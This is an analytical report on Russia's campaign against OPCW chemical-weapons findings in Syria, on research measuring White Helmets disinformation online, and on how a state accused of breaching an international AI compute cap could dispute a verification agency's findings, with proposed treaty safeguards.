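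Russia may believe its legal argument, which would explain why it has kept to it since Assad fell. But it also has a new interest in the outcome, because a successful challenge to the IIT's legitimacy would also weaken any finding against Russian troops in Ukraine. Tarabrin said that the 2018 decision concerned only Syria, but its paragraph 20 applies to any State Party investigating an attack on its own territory. Rampling welcomed the Secretariat's commitment to help Ukraine identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals at the front.

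### What the campaign achieved

Russia's greatest success was preventing punishment. The Security Council had decided in Resolution 2118 to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and the use of force, if Syria used chemical weapons. It never did, although the JIM and later the IIT blamed Syria's forces. The OPCW could take away Syria's vote in The Hague, but it could not impose sanctions or send anyone to court.

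The vetoes also delayed attribution. The IIT's first report came almost two and a half years after the JIM's last, and some evidence will have disappeared in that time as witnesses scattered and front lines moved. No one can say how much stronger the Saraqib and Douma cases would be if investigators had started on them at once.

But Russia did not stop attribution, and the vetoes probably made its position worse in the long run. The JIM needed the Security Council to keep renewing it, so Russia could close it at any renewal. In its 2018 decision, the Conference expressly regretted that the mandate had lapsed and gave the work to a body in which Russia has no veto. The IIT's mandate has no expiry date, so Russia can only denounce its investigations. Had Russia accepted Japan's proposed 30-day extension and bargained over the JIM's methods, it might have kept an investigation that it could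 limit.

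## Studies of how far the counter-claims spread and what they changed

Russia kept losing votes at the OPCW, but its side of the argument was much more prominent than the opposing side on parts of social media. Researchers have measured this mainly by studying the debate over the White Helmets (Syria Civil Defence), volunteer rescuers who worked in opposition areas and filmed their missions with helmet cameras. Western governments funded the group, its members were among the first to report the Douma attack, and in many versions of the staging hypothesis they faked the evidence. Most of the data come from Twitter (now X), which gave researchers more access than other large platforms did.

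### One article on many websites

Starbird, Arif and colleagues (2018), in *Ecosystem or Echo-System?*, collected 135,827 tweets that mentioned the White Helmets between 27 May and 9 September 2017, and followed their links to 1,680 news articles. They compared the wording of the articles by computer and treated two as the same if they were at least 85 per cent similar. By that measure, 558 of the articles also appeared on another website, and 63 per cent of the tweets with links pointed to one of those 558 articles.

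The websites formed two main groups. One had 40 sites, including large newspapers, which had mostly carried a single Associated Press report on the murder of seven White Helmets. The other had 110 sites, which were highly critical of the White Helmets, and tweets linked to them four times as often. A few sites, such as 21st Century Wire and MintPress News, wrote much of the critical material. The Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik supplied more, and smaller sites copied this material.

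Newspapers reprint agency reports every day, so copying isn't a sign of dishonesty. But someone who finds the same accusation on five websites may think five sources have confirmed it when only one author wrote it.

### The louder side on Twitter

*Cross-Platform Disinformation Campaigns* (Wilson and Starbird, 2020) used a larger dataset of 913,028 English-language tweets from May 2017 to June 2018, a period that includes the Douma attack. The researchers linked accounts that retweeted each other, and an algorithm found two large clusters. They then read samples of the tweets to establish how the account users in each cluster viewed the White Helmets. The suspension figures below come from the paper's *Online Appendix* (2020).

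| | Supportive cluster | Critical cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 70,670 | 97,440 |
| Tweets | 208,265 | 633,762 |
| Tweets per account | 2.95 | 6.50 |
| Tweets linking to YouTube | 2,225 | 43,340 |
| Accounts suspended by December 2019 | 5.8% | 13.9% |

The critical cluster had 38 per cent more accounts but three times as many tweets, so its lead in tweets came mostly from members posting more often. Its most retweeted member was Vanessa Beeley, a writer for 21st Century Wire, with 63,380 retweets, compared with 29,375 for the White Helmets' English account. RT interviewed her and published her articles, and she posted its videos. *Cross-platform Information Operations* (Wilson and Starbird, 2021) found that the critics also kept a presence on smaller platforms in case the big ones removed their material.

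Activity peaked with the Douma attack in April 2018, when the critical cluster posted 41 per cent of all its tweets, compared with 18 per cent for the supportive cluster. The critical cluster's first tweets about the attack came about four hours after the first reports, before anyone could have investigated.

One false claim from that month spread much further than its correction. A cardiologist tweeted that the White Helmets had faked a photograph of injured children, claiming that the electrode pads were in the wrong place. He later admitted that they were in the right place. Olivia Solon, a Guardian journalist, counted 12,000 retweets of the accusation and 22 of the correction. Her own tweet comparing the two numbers got more than 4,600 retweets, but it spread mainly among supporters of the White Helmets, who were least likely to need the correction.

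### How large was the audience?

Those figures cover only tweets containing the words "white helmets", so the dominance of the counter-claims in them may not reflect their wider reach. Beers, Wilson and Starbird (2022) give a better sense of scale in *The Demographics of United States Facebook Engagement with the Alternative Media Ecosystem*. They classified websites as mainstream or alternative, mostly from sharing patterns on Twitter, and counted how often Facebook users in the United States had seen links to them over the same 13 months. The last column is calculated from their totals.

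| Subject of the link | Views, alternative sites | Views, mainstream sites | Alternative share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White Helmets | 7.1 million | 2.4 million | 75% |
| Syria | 99.5 million | 460.7 million | 18% |
| Anything | 6.1 billion | 59.7 billion | 9% |

The critics dominated discussion of the White Helmets, a narrow topic that mainstream outlets gave little attention. People looking for information about the group would mostly have found material attacking it, but most Americans who saw news about Syria on Facebook got it from conventional sources.

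The numbers are rough. Facebook added random noise to protect privacy and included only links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times. Many links led to sites that the researchers did not classify, and an article about Syria on an alternative site did not necessarily deny anything.

Right-leaning users normally view these alternative sites about five times as much as left-leaning users, but on Syria the left shared the sites' articles almost as often as the right. Beers and colleagues connect this with Iraq. The US government had justified the 2003 invasion with false claims about weapons of mass destruction, so left-leaning Americans had a sound reason to distrust the next accusation of that kind.

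### State outlets, sincere sceptics and coordinated accounts

State outlets are the easiest to identify, because embassies and broadcasters such as RT post under their own names. Three Russian government accounts and RT were among the 20 most retweeted accounts in Wilson and Starbird's critical cluster.

Researchers look for coordinated accounts by searching for behaviour that would be unlikely among independent people. In *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) examined over a million English and Arabic tweets, posted by about 42,000 accounts between April 2018 and March 2019. They linked two accounts if both had posted tweets at least 70 per cent alike within ten seconds of each other, and kept only accounts with repeated matches. One of the groups they found was a "factory" of news websites with different names but identical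 content, which dozens of accounts promoted at the same moment.

Share buttons on news sites give every reader the same text to post, so identical tweets can appear without coordination. Pacheco and colleagues checked for this using a New York Times headline about the evacuation of White Helmets from Syria. The button had produced eight tweets over 16 hours, no two in the same minute, while a group of accounts using an automation service had produced three times as many within one minute. So the method does detect automation, but that group was spreading a mainstream headline, not a claim that anyone had staged an attack. The researchers say their method cannot separate malicious from harmless coordination, and they do not estimate how much of the whole debate came from coordinated accounts.

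Coordination doesn't imply insincerity either. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) applies the same general approach to several topics. The largest group found on one day was 404 accounts that had posted calls for stricter gun control through the same app. Many may have belonged to real people who had signed up to a cause.

The clearest sign of an organised attack on an official finding came on 28 October 2017, two days after the JIM blamed Syria for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Within four hours, 994 accounts posted 1,070 tweets, nearly all retweets of the same two messages attacking the report. Twitter later suspended more than half of the accounts. Wilson and Starbird think the burst was coordinated and probably automated, and their interpretation is convincing. But the burst made up only a small share of the critical cluster's tweets over the whole period, less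 than 0.2 per cent.

Sincere sceptics are the hardest group to identify. Wilson and Starbird often could not tell, even after dozens of hours of reading, whether an account belonged to an activist or a political organisation. They suspected fake personas on both sides. Suspensions are a poor guide to which accounts were deceptive, because Twitter did not publish its reasons and could also suspend accounts for spam or abuse.

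A map of retweets also cannot reveal private contacts. Paul McKeigue, an Edinburgh professor and member of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, corresponded for three months with someone he took for a Russian intelligence officer. According to New Lines Magazine's *How an Email Sting Operation Unearthed a pro-Assad Conspiracy*, his emails exposed contacts between critics of the OPCW and Russian diplomats. The correspondence does not show that he was insincere. New Lines Magazine's *The Echo Chamber of Syrian Chemical Weapons Conspiracy Theorists* is hostile to the Westerners who defended Assad over the 2013 Ghouta attack, but it still describes many of them as "apparently sincere people". A person can believe that Syria is innocent and also welcome Russian help in saying so, so the categories "sincere sceptic" and "state-backed" can overlap.

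### The 2022 report on 28 accounts

The Syria Campaign's *Deadly Disinformation*, published in June 2022, covers the most years and drew the most criticism. It rests on research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online manipulation. ISD and the Syria Campaign chose 28 people, outlets and official accounts that they regarded as spreading disinformation about Syria (ISD 2022). The 28 posted about 900,000 tweets between 2015 and 2021. A keyword filter reduced these to about 47,000, of which 19,000 were original posts. Other users retweeted the original posts 671,000 times. About 17,000 of the tweets disputed the OPCW's reports, which became the main subject in 2019, the year of the leaks. Three Russian government accounts produced 5 per cent of the material overall, but received 13 per cent of the retweets around the time of the Douma attack.

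ISD concluded that a small group had spread a large amount of disinformation. Its design could hardly have produced any other result, since it looked only at accounts chosen for spreading disinformation and had no total for the wider debate to compare them with. It also filtered posts by keyword, which cannot separate a false claim about the OPCW from a fair one, and ISD acknowledged that some posts containing no disinformation would get through. For example, an accurate tweet complaining that the FFM had left the German toxicologists out of its final report could easily have counted as a distortion of the OPCW's findings. The leaked documents were genuine, and one of them records a protest that the OPCW largely accepted, but the Syria Campaign says they were "later found to lack credibility".

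The Syria Campaign, which commissioned the research, is an advocacy group and was not neutral. Wilson and Starbird's appendix lists it as the manager of a White Helmets website, so the research was about attacks on people it promoted. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, funded the research.

Aaron Maté of The Grayzone, whom the Syria Campaign named as the most prolific of the 28 since 2020, responded in Maté (2022), *NATO-Backed Network of Syria Dirty War Propagandists Identified*. He said that the Guardian's sources for its article on the research were NATO-funded, and noted that the newspaper had removed the words "Russia-backed" from its headline. His point about the headline is the stronger one, because ISD's data show that the accounts often made the same claims as Moscow, which is not evidence that Moscow backed each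 of them.

The US military helped fund some of the academic work. Wilson and Starbird had grants from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Pacheco and colleagues had support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and from the Knight Foundation and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory also funded a related study, Horawalavithana, Ng and Iamnitchi (2020), *Twitter Is the Megaphone of Cross-platform Messaging on the White Helmets*. The United States had bombed Syria in response to the reported chemical attack in Douma, so its armed forces had an interest in how people saw critics of the bombing.

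This is little reason to doubt the counts, which others can check against the tweet identifiers Wilson and Starbird published, but it is a better reason to be careful with the word "disinformation". They define it as deliberately false or misleading information, but they do not judge whether any particular claim was true, and they rely partly on earlier research and journalism for the label.

### Did anyone change their mind?

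A retweet shows that someone passed a claim on, perhaps to people who already believed it. None of these studies measured people's opinions before and after they saw a counter-claim.

The Syria Campaign and ISD tried to fill this gap with 29 interviews, though the Syria Campaign admits that nobody can measure the effect precisely. Almost all the policymakers said they had not been fooled, but most described colleagues or foreign counterparts who had. This is weak evidence, because people tend to think others more gullible than themselves. A former Western diplomat said India and Brazil would at least hint that "the whole story's not clear". An advocate who worked with the UN thought Indian representatives did not necessarily believe the claims, but used them to avoid discussing the facts. James Jeffrey, a former US envoy for Syria, said nobody believed Assad wasn't using chemical weapons,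 and the real argument was over what to do. If the advocate and Jeffrey are right, the counter-claims were more useful as an excuse than as a means of persuasion.

The campaign also affected researchers who were studying it critically. Starbird and colleagues wrote that after hundreds of hours with the material they were often confused about "what and whom to believe", although few members of the public would ever read so much of it.

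Experiments on other kinds of attack give better evidence of cause and effect. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which 2,025 people chose between responses to imaginary cyberattacks on the United States. Intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible, for example, or 40 per cent certain that Britain was. Support for retaliation fell as the stated certainty fell. An accused state therefore benefits if it reduces confidence in a finding, even if it convinces no one that it is innocent.

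A denial may reduce public support for escalation even when the evidence is good. In three survey experiments, Americans read that Iran or Qatar had attacked US commercial ships, along with evidence of that country's guilt. Those who read that the country denied the attack were less willing to escalate than those who read that it had claimed responsibility, partly because they were less certain of its guilt. But Assad's government was never going to claim responsibility, and the experiments do not show how much a denial achieves compared with silence.

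Confidence in a finding may also depend on who endorses it. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* uses survey data and two experiments in the United States to examine how endorsements by politicians, intelligence agencies and independent organisations affect confidence in accusations over cyberattacks. It reports that Americans were polarised, particularly over the threat from Russia.

None of these experiments tested the situation the OPCW faced, in which an international body names a culprit and a rival government then rejects the finding. Researchers could easily test this by showing all participants a summary of the IIT's Douma findings, adding Russia's denial for some and Henderson's paper for others, and asking how likely they thought it was that a Syrian helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Another group could read both Henderson's paper and the IIT's reply to it.

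Votes at the OPCW are the closest available measure of whether the counter-claims persuaded governments. Fewer governments voted against action on Syria in 2021 than in 2018, even though the OPCW had become the critics' main target by then. If the counter-claims had convinced many governments, opposition should have grown. Abstentions rose, which is consistent with the campaign spreading doubt, but some states may have abstained to avoid offending either side, and the votes were on different questions. Governments can also consult diplomats and intelligence reports, so their resistance to the counter-claims is poor evidence of what the public believed.

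## How an accused state could discredit an AI verification agency

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI development and no international body has the power to check whether states comply with such limits, though governments have begun to discuss the subject. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, describes a week in September when 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Later that week the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and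 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

In July 2026, 29 countries, including China and Russia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says the organisation aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but does not mention inspectors.

The rest has only been proposed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty that would create its own agency. Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW at the time of the Douma attack, has joined the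 former Irish president Mary Robinson in calling for governments to manage AI as they have managed other global risks (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole idea in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI. It concentrates on technical feasibility and leaves open how states would settle a dispute about a finding, which turned out to be the hardest part in Syria.

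### What evidence would the agency have?

Most of these proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers train models on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. The chips can be counted, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

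| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip records (sales, serial numbers, a registry) | Who bought the chips and where they should be | What the chips computed |
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Who uses it and for what |
| Power data | That a site ran hard and without pause | Whether it was training AI |
| Computing logs and monitoring devices | Which programs ran and for how long | Whether anyone tampered with the logs or devices |
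| Inspections | That the declared chips are present and match the records | What happened before the visit, and at other sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Intentions, orders and undeclared projects | Whether the person is honest and well informed |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | How outsiders can check it |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. But inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) likewise lists on-site inspections as established but invasive, and suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial for later agreements.

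To accuse a state, the agency would have to combine several kinds of evidence to show that the chips existed, that they were running and training a model, that the training exceeded the limit, and that the state was responsible. Proving responsibility could be harder than at Douma, where only two governments had aircraft over the city, because data centres rent chips to customers, some of them abroad. A government could accept all the agency's other findings about a training run and still say that a private company, or a foreign one, had done it without permission.

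### Denying the mandate and limiting access

Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave nobody the power to say who had used a chemical weapon. A state accused of breaking an AI agreement might not have to challenge the power to assign blame, because it could dispute what the agreement covers.

The current vocabulary would help an accused state. The White House said Trump and Xi agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A US executive order of 29 September defines "super intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covered. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, objects that the word can no longer mark a line beyond which systems need closer checks. A treaty that restricted "super intelligence" in this sense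 would cover every chatbot, and an accused state could reasonably say that nobody had meant that.

A numerical cap is clearer but still leaves room for argument. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and cap post-training (further training of an existing model) at 10²³. A state could say that the agency had put its project in the wrong category. Rules on research would be vaguer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check a ban on certain kinds of AI research, but deliberately leaves open which kinds. If the negotiators also left this open, the agency would have to interpret the agreement each time it made a finding.

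An accused state could justify refusing access more easily than Syria could. A data centre may hold customers' private data and unpublished training methods. It may also hold a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone who copies them has the model. The draft treaty would require the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and the state could cite that clause to keep inspectors out of particular rooms. It could then complain that the inspectors had seen too little, as Russia did about the OPCW.

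States can also withdraw access they once granted. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that in 2023 Russia stopped allowing inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Losing physical access would do severe harm to an AI agency, because the paper relies on it to make up for technical methods that don't exist yet.

### How hard did the chips work?

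Chips, like chlorine, have many lawful uses. A data centre might be forecasting the weather, running experiments or answering questions from millions of users. Power data alone would rarely show what a site is used for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that the US government has identified.

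But suppose the agency has overcome those problems. An agreement caps each training run at 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The agency establishes that a state used 10,000 chips for one 30-day run, and that each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100, launched in 2022. The state accepts these figures but says the run stayed under the cap.

Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so at full speed the chips would have done:

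10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Chips never run at full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The share of full speed that they achieve is called utilisation. The run broke the cap if utilisation was above 19.3 per cent. The agency assumes 40 per cent, which gives about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the cap. The state says its engineers managed only 15 per cent, which gives about 3.9 × 10²⁴ and would make the run legal.

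The finding therefore depends on a contested utilisation figure, as Henderson's conclusion about Location 2 depended on the drop height. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, and that there is no simple way to work it out, even from physical measurements such as power use. It also says that developers commonly achieve about 50 per cent in training. That makes the agency's assumption reasonable and the state's figure suspiciously low, but a poor network or frequent crashes could explain the low figure. The state would only have to persuade enough governments that its figure might be right.

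The two sides could also disagree about what counts as an operation. Developers often have chips repeat a calculation because that is quicker than storing the result. If utilisation was 25 per cent, the run used 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If a quarter of these were repeats, leaving them out would bring the total down to 4.9 × 10²⁴, just under the cap. The state would therefore have a second defence if the agreement had no rule on whether repeats count. The agency might reply that the run could have used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here. In that case, even 15 per cent utilisation would break the cap.

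The room for such arguments depends heavily on where the negotiators set the cap. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a fixed cap on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. For the same chips and the same 30 days:

| Cap on one training run | Utilisation at which the run breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 3.9% |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 19.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 38.6% |
| 10²⁷ | Impossible in 30 days, even at 100% |

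The dispute is worst when the cap falls in the range of utilisation that competent engineers could plausibly report. Under the strictest cap, the state would have to claim that its chips had been almost idle for a month, which few people would believe, and under the loosest there would be nothing to investigate.

Nobody measured the helicopter's height at Douma, but instruments could record a great deal about how heavily the chips were used during a training run. The agency could also ask the state to declare the details of the run, then repeat randomly chosen parts on computers both sides trust and check whether the results match.

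Even a successful check of this kind would not account for all of the chips' time. If the declared run took 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, efficient engineers using 40 per cent of the chips' capacity could have finished it in just over 11 days. The agency would want to know what the chips did for the other 19 days. Neither a guilty state nor an honest state with bad engineers would have a good answer. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false alarms, and suggest using more realistic estimates and helping states to run their chips more efficiently.

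### The inspector who disagrees

Some of the agency's staff might well prefer the 15 per cent figure. They could be sincere and competent, as Henderson and Whelan probably were, and an internal paper with that lower figure would be as useful to the accused state as the Engineering Assessment was to Russia. Few outsiders could judge the paper, because almost nobody has an intuition about the utilisation of 10,000 chips, whereas most people have some idea of what happens when a heavy object hits a roof.

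How often inspectors disagreed would depend on what the agency had to decide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and argues that no comparable method can detect in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Studying the inside of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Counting operations is fairly close to a physical measurement. If the agency instead had to decide whether a model was dangerous, some inspectors would almost certainly dissent, and much of their dissent would be justified.

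The agency would also have trouble finding inspectors without an apparent conflict of interest. Few people have run very large training projects, and most of them have worked for a handful of companies in the United States and China. An accused state could cite the career of any expert who supported the finding as evidence of bias, and the agency's defenders could do the same to the dissenter.

### Secret sources and forged evidence

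The IIT would not say who had recorded the helicopter flights from Dumayr. An AI agency would face the same problem whenever it relied on national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues describe as more adversarial than other methods and harder for third parties to verify. Under the 2025 draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own verification alongside the agency's. If the agency accused China on the basis of American intercepts, China would call it an American accusation, and people who remembered the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons in 2003 would have a reason to take that objection seriously.

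AI can produce convincing emails, recordings and computer logs, which makes it easier to frame a state with forged evidence and easier for a guilty state to dismiss genuine evidence as forged. Investigators will probably have to set aside more material like the unverified radio transcript from Douma. If documents leaked from an AI company, the accused state would probably respond with a new staging hypothesis, in which a rival government had invented the whole project.

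Cryptography offers some protection, because a chip or monitoring device can sign its records with a secret key so that anyone can detect later changes. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the key and the hardware. Scher and Thiergart identify protecting that key as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. An accused state could claim that a foreign intelligence service had copied the key. China could add that American companies had designed the chips. The United States would be just as suspicious of Chinese hardware. These claims might be false in a given case, but the agency could not dismiss them as absurd.

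### Delay

The FFM took almost 11 months to publish its final report on Douma. In that time, the state in the example could complete ten more 30-day training runs. The IIT's report took nearly five years, and by then the disputed model would probably be obsolete.

Delay helped Syria because memories faded and evidence disappeared. It would help a state developing AI more directly, because the state could use the model while the argument continued. An AI agency would exist largely to stop dangerous projects before they were finished, whereas the finding on Douma concerned an attack that had already happened.

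Baker and colleagues therefore consider precautionary pauses, in which a state would switch off some or all of its AI chips during an investigation. This would remove the benefit of delay at declared sites, but it would be very expensive for an innocent state. Its government would have good reason to contest the order, and a mistaken pause would damage the agency more than a mistaken report.

### How the dispute would differ from the one over Syria

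Critics of the Douma findings had to explain 43 bodies and holes in two roofs. A state that exceeded a training cap would have no comparable physical evidence to explain, and could simply say that the run was smaller than the agency thought. A trained model might survive as evidence, but its abilities don't reveal how many operations went into it, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The public would also be less likely to care about an excessive number of operations than about photographs of dead children, so governments would probably face less pressure.

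Other differences favour the agency. Many of the best records would be outside the accused state's control, held by chip makers and their suppliers in other countries. Syria could report that the Douma cylinders had been destroyed, but a state could not destroy every copy of a sales record held abroad. Even without the power to demand documents, the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

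The agency could also collect evidence before a dispute began. The FFM could start work in Douma only two weeks after the attack of 7 April 2018, whereas meters and cameras in a data centre could run for years in peacetime, under rules the state had accepted. And engineers can repeat a computation almost exactly, which is not possible with an attack.

These advantages apply mainly to data centres that states have declared. At these sites, an agency with working instruments could have better evidence than the OPCW ever had in Syria, and an accused state would find that evidence hard to discredit. For an undeclared site, the agency would depend on satellite images, informants and foreign intelligence, and nearly all the objections raised over Syria would fully apply. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable only for data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the size of the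 data centre in the example.

The accused state's greatest advantage would be political. Syria had to rely on Russia's veto in the Security Council, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, each have their own and could block any UN sanctions against themselves. A veto would not stop an unwelcome report, though, if the investigators answered to a body without vetoes, as the IIT does.

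But the United States and China could also threaten to leave the agency. The OPCW carried on when Syria stopped cooperating because 192 other states still belonged to the Convention. An AI agency without the United States or China would have little left to verify. Its director might therefore hesitate to publish a finding against either country, and readers might doubt a finding that cleared one of them.

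### When the accused state is right

An innocent state would use many of the same arguments as a guilty one. It would protect its companies' secrets, question the agency's assumptions and ask to see the evidence, so none of this is a sign of guilt.

The agency would sometimes be wrong, too. Suppose that it checked 200 data centres every month and that each check had only a 1 per cent chance of producing a false alarm. It would still raise 24 false alarms a year. If real violations were rare, most of its suspicions would be unfounded, and one that became a public accusation could be quoted against it for decades. (These numbers are invented, but any system of frequent checks has this problem.)

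Accusing an agency of misuse is more serious than accusing it of error, and the UN inspections in Iraq show that the accusation can be justified. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had little staff of its own and borrowed experts and equipment from governments, including an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies.

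It was partly right. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that US intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams over three years. The equipment was hidden in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and it picked up Iraqi military communications, many of which had nothing to do with banned weapons. According to Gellman, UNSCOM did not know about this. UNSCOM had also been intercepting Iraqi communications separately, with help from several governments, but that operation served its mandate because it was meant to learn how Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors.

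But Iraq had also lied. It denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995, when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. It admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after a senior official defected the following month. The American espionage is no reason to doubt this, because the finding rested on import records and Iraq eventually confirmed it.

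UNSCOM's remaining suspicions proved less accurate. After the 2003 invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Inspectors had spent years looking for stocks that were mostly gone, while Iraq's earlier lies and poor records made its denials hard to believe. Iraq was right about the spying, wrong about its biological programme and mostly right about its chemical stockpile, so the answer to one of these questions could not settle the others.

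The espionage did the most harm by keeping inspectors out of Iraq. UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and revelations about the spying over the following months ended any realistic chance of their return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that employed its own staff, but Iraq did not let it in until November 2002. For almost four years, neither body had inspectors in the country, and foreign governments had to guess what Iraq was doing.

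An AI verification agency would be a more attractive target for spies than UNSCOM was. The Americans learned about Iraq's army through UNSCOM's inspectors, but a device installed to monitor a data centre might let a rival steal the AI model itself, which could be worth billions of dollars and have military uses. A government that refused such a device might be hiding a violation, or it might fear that the device would be used for spying, as the inspections were in Iraq.

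Baker and colleagues would reduce the risk by having automated systems examine the sensitive data and report as little as possible, ideally just whether the state had complied. That would protect secrets well but leave outsiders with almost nothing to check. In the example, other governments would hear that the run had broken the cap and would have to trust the agency's figure of 40 per cent.

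## Rules and methods that could protect an AI agency's findings

Negotiators could deprive an accused state of some of its best arguments by settling in the treaty, before any case arose, what the agency may decide, how sure it must be and who can stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, is the most detailed text on which to test such rules. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft takes several mechanisms from the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes one so that the United States or China could stop an inspection of itself.

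### A mandate to name the culprit

The OPCW received the power to say who carried out chemical attacks in June 2018, after the attacks on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. Russia could therefore say that its opponents had changed the rules mid-dispute. Granting that power in the original treaty would have removed most of the basis for this complaint. Including it in an AI treaty would make negotiations harder, because some governments that would let inspectors count their chips would refuse an agency that could accuse them by name. It is still better to settle the question before any government is accused.

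The draft treaty solves part of the problem. It forbids each state to permit oversized training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a government could not avoid responsibility by blaming a private company or a foreign customer. It also counts operations by whichever of two methods gives the higher figure, which settles the argument over 8-bit arithmetic in advance. The phrase "total operations" probably covers repeated calculations too, though this should be made explicit. However, the treaty does not assign any body to publish findings on who committed a violation.

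### Facts first, then the judgment of breach

The OPCW's investigators establish facts and leave governments to decide whether there was a breach. This division of roles answers the charge that inspectors judge states. For a disputed training run, the agency would report the number of chips, the hours they ran and the plausible range of utilisation. Member states would then decide whether the run was a breach and how to respond.

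Dividing the facts among different teams is riskier. Arias used the limits of the FFM's mandate as a reason for leaving out Henderson's conclusions. An AI agency should let one team follow the evidence from the chips to whoever ordered the run. The OPCW's arrangement did have one advantage because the IIT re-examined the FFM's work with new experts. An agency could keep that advantage by having a second team review the first team's report.

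The draft treaty does not separate the two tasks. Its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, approves special inspections, appoints and can dismiss the head of the technical body, and decides whether anyone has violated the agreement. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. China could probably block a finding about how many chips it had used as easily as a decision to punish it for using them.

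### How sure the agency must be

When an agency publishes its standard of proof, the accused know what it has to show, and critics find it harder to demand certainty after the fact. The IIT did this well by defining "reasonable grounds" in its first report. An AI agency would need more than one standard, because its actions could range from asking a question to recommending sanctions.

The invented agency that checks 200 data centres a month, with a 1 per cent rate of false alarms, shows why. It raises 24 false alarms a year. Suppose that there is also one real violation a year, that each check detects a real violation 90 per cent of the time, and that the agency follows up every alarm with a second and then a third check, each independent of the others:

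| Checks that raised an alarm | Real violations per year | False alarms per year | Chance that the suspicion is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.9 | 24 | 4% |
| Two | 0.81 | 0.24 | 77% |
| Three | 0.73 | 0.0024 | 99.7% |

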